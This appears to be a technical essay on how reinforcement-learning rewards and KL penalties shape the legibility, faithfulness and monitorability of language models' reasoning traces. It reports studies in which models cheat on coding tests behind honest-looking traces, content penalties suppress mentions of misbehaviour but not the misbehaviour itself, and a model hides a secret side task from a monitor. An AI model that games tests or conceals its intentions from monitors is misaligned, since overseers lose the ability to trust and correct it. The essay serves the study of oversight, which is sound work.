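DeepSeek's format reward has the same weight as correctness, so a wrong answer with the right tags gets the same reward as a right answer without them. This breaks the rule that the outcome should outweigh other rewards. It probably matters only briefly, because once every attempt has the tags, the format reward is constant and drops out of the advantage.

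DeepSeek tested R1's language reward, which is the share of the trace's words in the intended language, by training a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without it. The reward kept the traces' language consistent, whereas traces trained without it mixed languages steadily more as training went on. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on maths and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces.

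The loss of accuracy can be larger in languages that the model knows less well. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model raised its accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that confining the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Mixing languages may therefore be partly useful, because it lets a model reason in the language it handles best. The same study found that R1 mixes languages despite the reward.

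A penalty on how reasoning is written can also change how the model reasons. A length penalty, for example, may remove a check that would have caught a mistake. These side effects at least tend to affect accuracy, which a trainer can measure.

A measure of form can also miss what it is meant to detect. In *Stop Summation*, the repetition detector missed repeats once the model began to reword them.

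### Penalising what the trace says

R1's training also included a content signal. In the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, learned reward models scored its responses to general prompts. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning trace as well, so R1 could lose reward for something it wrote only while reasoning.

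Such a signal trains the model to avoid whatever triggers the penalty, which may be the behaviour or only its mention. Suppose a trainer wants to stop C's trick and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for any trace that mentions striking out digits. C's reward falls from 1 to 0.5. The model could get back to 1 by dividing by 16, as A does, or by striking out the sixes without writing it down, so the reward doesn't favour the sound method. The incentive is worse if the unwanted behaviour itself raises the outcome reward, as cheating on a program's tests does, because the model then gets more reward by continuing the behaviour without mentioning it than by giving it up.

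A model has less incentive to leave out a long calculation if it can only do the calculation by writing it out, because omitting it would reduce accuracy. Content penalties should therefore suppress short remarks and simple intentions more easily than complicated plans. But a model may need very little text to decide on a shortcut, and readers of the trace often most want to see that text.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) confirmed that strong penalties on content can remove mention of a behaviour from the trace without removing the behaviour itself. OpenAI also found that light pressure can improve performance and behaviour. The problem with content penalties is that a trainer can't easily tell when they have stopped working, because the trace was the means of checking. OpenAI advised developers against strong pressure on traces and suggested that those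 who want to show users a presentable version have a separate model summarise or clean up the trace.

When the behaviour is visible in the answer or in the model's actions, a trainer can penalise it there without penalising the trace. For C's trick, the trainer can add more fractions on which striking out digits gives a wrong result. Penalising unfaithful traces instead would require an independent way to know what the model was really doing.

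### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic tries to keep reasoning traces out of the reward. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. In 2026 it made a broader statement, that it does not generally train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. Taken literally, this covers the form of the reasoning as well as its content, so it differs from the policy DeepSeek described for R1.

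Anthropic disclosed a lapse in this policy in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited set of customers that April. A technical error had let reward code see the trace in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths environments. In some cases, the code that received the traces included preference models, which are learned judges of quality. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

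A separate error had already affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the reward took account of the trace in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Those episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The share is small, but the content of the trace gives a judge an obvious reason to score such reports differently.

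In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research treated the incidents mainly as a failure of process. It counted Claude Opus 4 as a third case, where the cause seems to have been unclear priorities rather than a bug. It estimated that noticing the larger error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new training environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

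The arithmetic supports Redwood on the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of containing at least one. For the smaller error the chance is at most 1%, so spot checks would almost certainly have missed it. Redwood's other suggestion, changing only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes, would work better there.

Redwood also gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the problem, and noted that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on being able to read traces. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the same mistake. OpenAI later built a system to scan for this mistake automatically, and found that graders had seen traces in some of its own training runs.

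### From exposure to harm

Reward code can have access to a trace without the trace affecting the reward. A program that receives A's whole solution but compares only the final fraction with 1/4 gives the same reward, and so produces the same update, as one that receives only the fraction. For access to make traces less open, the score has to depend on the trace's content and be lower for solutions that reveal something than for others in the same group. The model also has to receive enough of this pressure to change how it usually writes its reasoning.

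Anthropic said the error would have applied some supervision to the traces, but it did not know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets was plausible. In one reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance. This suggests that the original wording probably did not contain hidden useful information, though the test can't detect thoughts the model never wrote down.

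There are signs that reasoning traces have become less open, but the cause is unclear. In a test that told models to complete a secret side task without arousing suspicion, Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. The accidental exposure is one possible cause. Anthropic pointed to another. Its newer models learn early in training from traces written by older models, and some of those may have been trained with direct penalties for unwanted content. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the accidents were not the main cause. He thought it more likely that training on visible answers also affects the trace, because models don't sharply separate the two and sometimes think in the answer.

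Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which it accidentally graded reasoning traces during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that showing the grader the trace had no easily measured effect on its scores, and that a general measure of how well the traces reveal behaviour stayed about constant. It also retrained a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

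Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining doubt is about rare but important content. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the average score would barely change, but the training run is so large that this might still be enough to stop the mentions. Redwood's rough estimate was a chance of around 3% that the exposure had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or similar content. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's case, where the exposed share was larger and there is less published evidence about its effect.

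When the reward excludes reasoning traces, nothing in it keeps them readable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released that June, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This makes the reasoning less legible but is not evidence of concealment. To prevent it without grading the trace, a trainer would need some other constraint on how the model writes.

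## Keeping the model close to a readable reference model

The KL penalty discourages text that the reference model would be unlikely to write, so it constrains how a model writes without anyone grading the trace.

### The objective and its optimum

With $r(y)$ for the outcome reward of solution $y$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

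The second expectation is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much reward one unit of it costs.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best policy under this objective looks like. Putting both terms under one expectation gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

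The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all texts don't add up to 1. Dividing it by their total, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, plus $\beta \log Z$, which doesn't depend on the policy. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies the reference's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the reward.

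Two solutions with the same reward therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, a property that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives. A and C both earn 1 for their answer, so if the reference writes A three times as often as C, $\pi^*$ does too. The penalty preserves this ratio whether or not A's reasoning is sound.

The penalty also works token by token. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the total reward is

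$$r(y) + \sum_t \beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations usually give the main reward at the end of the text but apply the penalty for departing from the reference model token by token. This makes the penalty a process signal that needs no labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) splits the penalty into a reward for tokens with high probability under the reference model and a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

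Closeness to the reference model is a weak process signal, because a step can be likely under that model and still be wrong. It also does little to discourage padding. Language models readily continue a repetition once it has started, so D's later restatements would add almost no penalty.

### Pricing a drift into shorthand

Suppose the reference writes readable traces 99% of the time and a terse shorthand 1% of the time, and that shorthand earns 0.1 more reward. A gap of that size is plausible. In the fraction example, the length penalty gave C 0.1 more than A for being 20 tokens shorter. If $s$ is the share of shorthand under the best policy, then

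$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\, e^{0.1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 2.7, and shorthand rises from 1% to about 3%. At $\beta = 0.02$ it is about 148, and shorthand rises to about 60%. At $\beta = 0.005$ it is about 485 million, and only one trace in five million is still readable.

The constraint therefore discourages drift without forbidding it. A policy that wrote only shorthand would have a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.46, far more than the 0.1 gain in reward. At $\beta = 0.02$ it would be 0.09, slightly less than the gain. If shorthand brought no extra reward, its share would stay at 1% for any positive $\beta$. The penalty should therefore work well against aimless drift but badly against drift that increases reward.

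The penalty also depends on how likely the reference model is to continue in the new style once a trace has begun in it. Here, once the first few words are in shorthand, the reference would continue in shorthand too, so the remaining tokens add almost nothing and a long trace is penalized little more than a short one. A style that the reference never uses adds to the penalty at every token. If the reference gives each token a tenth of the probability that the policy does, a trace of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of about 2,300. Even at $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is 2.3, more than twice the reward for a right answer. This suggests that an invented language should be much harder to reach in training than clipped notes or a mixture of English and Chinese, which a reference model may already write occasionally.

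GRPO can make the penalty much weaker than these figures suggest, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the KL term. In a group of right answers where half are in shorthand, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the reward gap of 0.1 becomes 2. A coefficient of 0.1 then has the same effect as 0.005 would with the raw rewards. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later DeepSeek model, avoids this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

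Another option is to fix how far the policy drifts from the reference model and let the penalty weight $\beta$ vary. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first project to train language models on human preferences chose a target divergence and raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the policy was above the target, or lowered it when the policy was below. If the extra reward for shorthand doubled to 0.2, a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 would let shorthand's share rise from 3% to 7%, while this method would raise $\beta$ until the share was back at 3%.

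### Which direction to measure

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The objective above uses the reverse KL, which averages over texts that the policy writes and charges for those that the reference finds unlikely. The forward KL averages over texts that the reference writes and charges the policy for no longer writing them. For the shorthand example, the two lead to different optima:

| $\beta$ | Shorthand under reverse KL | Shorthand under forward KL |
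|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.005 | over 99.9999% | 95% |

Forward KL allows more drift at the higher coefficients, but its penalty grows without limit as readable traces disappear, so some always remain. It is much less sensitive than reverse KL to how strange the new text is. Suppose half of the policy's traces are in a style that the reference would use once in a billion traces. The reverse KL is then about 9.7, while the forward KL is 0.69 and would be about the same for a far more ordinary style that the reference also hardly ever used. Reverse KL seems the better choice for keeping traces readable, unless the main worry is that readable reasoning will vanish completely.

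Reverse KL is also more convenient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that forward KL needs samples from the reference model, while reverse KL can use the policy samples that training already produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses forward KL despite the extra work, as well as the more symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, to keep a model's solutions from becoming too alike.

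### Estimating the penalty

No trainer can add up the divergence over every possible text, so in practice it comes from the tokens that the policy happened to write. Let $\rho$ be the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Two common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho \qquad\qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both estimates equal the reverse KL on average. The $k_3$ estimate is also never negative and usually less noisy, which is why GRPO adopted it. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, which can be wrong even when the estimate is correct on average.

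The gradient depends on where the trainer puts the estimate. In the reward, it lowers a solution's score like any other penalty. In the loss, the algorithm differentiates the estimate directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) worked through the four combinations and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
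|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | that of the reverse KL | stable, highest accuracy |
| $k_1$ in the loss | zero | unstable at some coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss (GRPO) | that of a forward KL at each token | stable, lower accuracy |

In the second row, the reference's probability doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out when the algorithm differentiates $k_1$. The remaining gradient averages to zero, so a trainer who uses this combination spends compute on a reference model but only adds noise to the updates.

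At $\beta = 0.05$, putting $k_1$ in the reward beat GRPO's arrangement on both models. On Qwen, the relative improvement was 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training data. On Llama, it was 16% on maths and 4% on science. These runs used a baseline that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so they don't contradict the collapses that Yao and colleagues saw with the KL term in the reward.

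GRPO's arrangement also weakens the penalty on unusual text. Liu and colleagues show that it pulls a token back with a strength of $1 - \rho$, where the exact reverse KL would use $-\log \rho$. Suppose the policy writes a token 60% of the time. If the reference would write it 1% of the time, the exact strength is 4.1 and GRPO's is 0.98. If the reference would write it once in a billion times, the exact strength rises to about 20, but GRPO's only rises to about 1. After multiplying by $\beta$, the pull against any token can't exceed $\beta$. In the shorthand example, if the first token settles the style and the rewards aren't divided by anything, GRPO would end up at the shares in the forward KL column.

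The opposite error occurs with tokens that the policy now rarely produces. When one appears in a sample, $1 - \rho$ can be a very large negative number. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to this. It makes the gradient unbiased by multiplying the estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the solution was sampled.

The trainer must also choose which tokens the penalty covers. The divergence of a whole solution equals the divergence of the reasoning trace plus the average divergence of the answer given the trace, so each part can have its own coefficient. Penalising only the answer lets the reasoning drift from the reference model. A penalty on the trace favours reasoning that resembles the reference model's, even when the model's behaviour has changed, so it could make the trace both more legible and less faithful.

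### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can stall training. As the policy improves, it diverges further from the reference, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that training stalls after a few hundred steps. The remedy, which the survey credits to a method called ProRL, is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

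Resets keep the policy learning, but they loosen the tie to the original model. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the second round multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so the exponent doubles. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the general result that, by round $i$, the optimum is the one that a coefficient of $\beta/i$ would give with the first reference. In the shorthand example at $\beta = 0.1$, the share of shorthand after each round would be:

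| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | 3% | 7% | 17% | 36% | 60% | 99.6% |

Five rounds at 0.1 allow as much drift as one round at 0.02. In practice, rounds usually stop before reaching the optimum, so the model would drift more slowly, but each reset still makes the drifted model the new reference.

The same study compared resets with keeping the first reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$. Resets did better on reward from human preferences, although both methods have the same theoretical optimum. The study attributes this to resets holding the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the last round. This is a reason to reset for performance, but a trainer who wants the penalty to preserve readable writing has reason to keep the first reference, since only that model is known to write readably.

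*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the sudden resets with a reference model that updates gradually, as a moving average of the policy's parameters. This penalises fast change more than total change, so the policy could drift slowly into shorthand with little penalty.

### The cost to exploration

With a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty, the best policy never reaches full accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its log-odds of a right answer are exactly $1/\beta$ higher than the reference's, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ solves it 99.98% of the time. But if the reference solves it once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it only 2% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises that to 99.8%.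 The penalty therefore lowers accuracy most on problems whose solutions the reference is least likely to write.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed this in a very small model, an 85-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained it to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out the steps, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few critical tokens, at the points where the model had to process the extra digit and tended to treat the number as a shorter one. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its starting value.

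Despite its title, the paper keeps the penalty but reweights it. It multiplies each token's term by a power of the reference model's confidence at that point, so the policy is penalized less for departing where the reference was unsure. Accuracy on eight-digit sums improved much faster. The experiment covers only one toy task, and the reweighting might work badly for readability. A reference model is often unsure how to begin a sentence, so the penalty for changing style there could also be small.

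*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe that many later ones copied, dropped the penalty. It argues that a model learning to write long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. That argument is about accuracy, and if people need to read the traces, a large move away from the starting model is a reason to keep a constraint.

Other results are more mixed. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles text and images did better on reasoning tasks without the penalty but worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, lower penalty coefficients gave higher accuracy when the policy trained on fresh samples. When it trained on samples from much older versions of itself, a coefficient of 0.005 stabilised otherwise unstable runs.

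A small penalty can also help exploration. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries with a penalty coefficient of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without the early penalty, entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off, whereas accuracy with the penalty kept improving well past that point. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, entropy also fell sharply without a penalty. These findings are compatible with Vassoyan and colleagues' result, because the penalty makes it harder to reach solutions that the reference almost never writes but also stops the policy from settling too early on one of the many solutions it does write.

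### What current recipes use

Open training reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly set the penalty's coefficient very low or to zero. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in removing the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". (The $\beta = 2$ in that report is the limit on a different ratio.) *Tmax* (2026) describes an outcome-only recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, who worked on it, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out.

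| Recipe | KL coefficient |
|---|---|
| *DAPO* | none |
| *UloRL* | none |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | varies by subject, weak or none for maths, no figures given |
| *GLM-5* | none |
| Kimi K2 to K3, as reported by Lambert | none, and no reference model |
| *Tmax* | 0 |
| *GUI-Libra* | 0.005 for 7-billion-parameter models |
| *ReToolSQL* | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |
| Default in open-instruct, a public training library, as reported by Lambert | 0.05 |

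In the worked example, shorthand would become dominant at a KL coefficient of 0.005 with either direction of KL. Only the open-instruct default is high enough to keep shorthand to a small share, and only with an exact reverse KL. Companies that don't publish their recipes may use other values.

Recent recipes do constrain the policy, but relative to the model that generated the training attempts rather than the readable reference model. Agents now take dozens of turns, and the software that generates their attempts often runs an older version of the policy or computes slightly different probabilities. Lambert reports that this mismatch has become the more pressing cause of failed runs. *GLM-5* therefore ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the generating and the training software. This keeps individual updates reliable but doesn't limit how far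 the policy can drift over thousands of updates, so it can't keep the traces close to those of the readable reference model.

### Evidence on readability

The idea that a KL penalty preserves readable reasoning is mostly an assumption. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the penalty's usual aims as stabilising results, preserving fluency and limiting reward hacking. The comparisons of coefficients above measured accuracy, reward, entropy or stability, none of which shows whether a person can follow a trace.

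The closest measurements come from older work. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. They attribute this to the objective, because without a penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, and nothing preserves other qualities of the model's writing. A strong enough penalty therefore plausibly protects fluency. But reasoning written in fluent sentences can still be impossible to follow, and those studies predate long reasoning traces.

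Some evidence also suggests that policies stay fairly close to their starting point without a penalty. Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tended to find the solutions nearest to the original model. How far the trained model diverged from the original predicted how much it forgot of earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The tendency to stay close could explain why many recipes without a penalty still produce usable models, but it wouldn't stop drift that increases the reward.

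DeepSeek's experience suggests that a weak penalty isn't enough. R1-Zero's traces became hard to read even though it trained with a KL term. R1-Zero is an imperfect test because its reference model changed during training and began as a base model that had never learned to write tidy reasoning. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept both the KL term and a language reward like R1's. It also restricted the policy during training to the tokens that had been available when it wrote the solution, and found that this helped keep the language consistent.

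## Whether readable reasoning still shows what the model is doing

A language reward or a KL penalty can keep a reasoning trace in ordinary sentences without making those sentences true. A model can write what looks like an honest attempt at a problem and then cheat in its answer. For people who read traces to find out what a model is doing, this can be worse than obvious shorthand, because nothing in the trace looks wrong.

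### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A trace can be legible (easy to follow) without being faithful (true to what the model does and why). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Monitorability therefore also depends on the monitor, which is usually another language model that reads the first model's actions, its trace or both.

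Suppose a model reduces 16/64 by striking out the sixes, and a monitor that sees only the trace is looking for invalid methods. The model might write any of these traces:

| Trace | Legible | Faithful | Monitor catches the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both numbers divide by 16, which gives 1/4." | yes | no | no |
| "Strike out the 6 in each number, which leaves 1/4." | yes | yes | yes |
| "x6x, 1/4" | no | yes | only if it can decode the shorthand |
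| "Divide both by 16. The sixes go, so 1/4." | yes | partly | yes |

The trace about dividing by 16 is easy to read, but readers can't learn anything about the real method from it. The last trace is partly false, but monitoring still works because it needs only one revealing remark.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe how a model reached its answer. Researchers often plant a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the model used it. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of cases it flags when the model used the hint by the share it doesn't flag when the model didn't. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

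### Cheating behind an honest-looking trace

Golechha, Black and Bloom, also of UK AISI, tested how a KL penalty affects faithfulness in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026). They trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve honestly less than 2% of the time. The tests had three loopholes. The prompt described them and included an instruction not to use them, but the researchers rewarded the models for passing the tests, even by cheating. The models learned to cheat with or without the penalty. A language model judged whether each trace matched the output. A trace counted as unfaithful if the model discussed an honest solution in it but then cheated.

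On Olmo-3-32b, traces were consistently less faithful with the penalty across three random seeds. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat and described the cheating in its trace. On Qwen-2.5-32b, with one seed, about 70% of traces were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.02, and it made up about 2–3% of the total loss.

UK AISI favors the explanation that the penalty suppresses the words that describe the cheating because the reference model rarely writes them. If so, the penalty's effect depends on whether the model needs those words to cheat. Suppose the reference model writes 1,000 ordinary traces for every trace that plans to cheat. A policy that always wrote the plan would have a divergence of $\ln 1{,}001 \approx 6.9$ on its traces, which gives a penalty of 0.14 at $\beta = 0.02$. The reward for a successful cheat in these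 experiments was 4. If cheating works only with a written plan, the reward easily outweighs the penalty and the trace stays faithful. If the model can cheat just as well without the plan, both kinds of trace get the same reward, and the penalty favors the trace that omits the plan.

The measurements fit this account. Divergence on reasoning tokens was much smaller when traces were unfaithful, so the model was cheating while its reasoning still resembled the reference model's. Memorising the three loopholes can't be the whole cause, because Olmo trained without the penalty could memorise them too and still described them. But memorising them may let a model cheat without writing out a plan. Qwen's high rate of unfaithful traces without the penalty needs another explanation, and the team suspects earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems.

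Applying the penalty only to the output roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways that supervising only the output can still change the trace, and either might explain the remaining unfaithful traces. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to producing safe-looking traces. Second, because the output follows from the trace, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

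Penalising unfaithfulness directly worked better. When the team subtracted 0.5 for each trace the judge marked as unfaithful, almost all traces became faithful. Unlike a penalty for mentioning cheating, this one favours traces that disclose it. But the same judge supplied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement could come from traces that satisfy the judge without being faithful. The team was also unsure whether optimising for faithfulness has harmful side effects.

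The models that cheated with faithful traces also did about three times worse on separate tests of misaligned behaviour. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating may absorb the behaviour more deeply, while one that cheats without mentioning it may only memorise a trick. The KL penalty's general restraint on the model can't fully explain the difference, because misalignment was also high in the run that combined the penalty with the reward for faithfulness. If the result holds up, making traces more faithful without fixing the loopholes could produce a model that is easier to monitor but more misaligned.

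The experiment was narrow, because the same three loopholes worked on every problem and real training environments are more varied. However, the team also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known loopholes in several test environments without writing any reasoning, so one condition for the effect already holds for some widely used models.

It is less clear how many developers use the penalty. UK AISI names DeepSeek and Kimi as examples, but most recent open recipes, including Kimi's, use little or no penalty. Other methods can exert similar pressure. For instance, in on-policy distillation, a model generates text and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities on it, which rewards traces the teacher would have written.

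The team relates its result to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which predicts trouble when a reward on the trace favours text that can't describe the computation needed to earn the outcome reward. The KL penalty can act as such a reward, so the team argues that a company claiming not to optimise its models' reasoning should also disclose indirect pressures like this one.

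### When outcome training makes traces more informative

There is a good argument that outcome training should make reasoning traces more faithful. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI pointed out that this training doesn't penalize what a model writes in its trace, and that it optimizes for the traces that help most in reaching a rewarded answer. Those traces should contain the thinking that matters to the answer. The argument is weakest in cases like the coding experiment, where the model can earn the reward without using the trace.

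Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured how much monitorability improves during ordinary outcome training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They then planted hints in test questions and scored a monitor with Guan and colleagues' measure. The gains depended heavily on the training data:

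| Training data | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The early figures use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would produce a small gain, and the 0.06 gain for science may be due to chance. The larger gains are harder to explain that way, especially for instruction following, where the model has to satisfy explicit constraints in the prompt.

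Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training after 600 steps on the other data raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 on Qwen3-4B, and from 0.42 to 0.57 on the smaller model. Part of this gain could come from the extra training. Better task performance did not reliably come with higher monitorability. On the smaller model, training only on instruction following made traces easier to monitor but substantially reduced the model's abilities.

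The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model either on maths problems it had solved in at most about half of its attempts or on easier ones. The average monitorability score was 0.21 after the hard problems and 0.39 after the easy ones. On maths tests alone, the scores were 0.06 and 0.45. They suspect that right answers were too rare on the hard problems for training to settle on consistent reasoning. UK AISI's coding problems were much harder still, so one would not expect outcome training to have improved faithfulness there. Raising the limit on solution length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered monitorability, from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly.

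It isn't clear that these gains mean the answer depends more on the reasoning. Checkpoints with higher scores tended to write less varied text and attend more to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the reasoning trace usually fell. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt might mention them more often without relying any more on its own reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could make models seem easier to monitor than they are.

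They checked by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and seeing whether the model's answer changed too. On Qwen3-4B, this measure agreed strongly with the monitorability score on most tasks. On the smaller model, the two agreed on maths but less consistently elsewhere. The gains therefore seem at least partly real, but a higher score from planted hints isn't enough to show that the reasoning is faithful.

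### Models that need the trace less

Outcome training encourages informative traces only while the model needs to write its reasoning down. A model that can control what it writes in its trace can also make the trace less informative. Researchers can test for this control more directly than they can test faithfulness.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reported such a test in March. It tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters, while solving standard benchmark problems. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing, then kept failing. Larger open models had slightly more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one 7-billion-parameter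 Olmo model trained on maths, it fell more than tenfold during training.

This was reassuring, but following a formatting instruction is only a rough proxy for hiding a plan, because a model that fails to write in lowercase could still leave out one incriminating sentence.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: a model's control over its trace and its ability to solve problems without writing one. It found that both reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control. The contrasting March result on reinforcement learning came from a single small model trained on maths, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the model and the training. A trainer therefore can't assume that more reinforcement learning will make a trace harder to manipulate.

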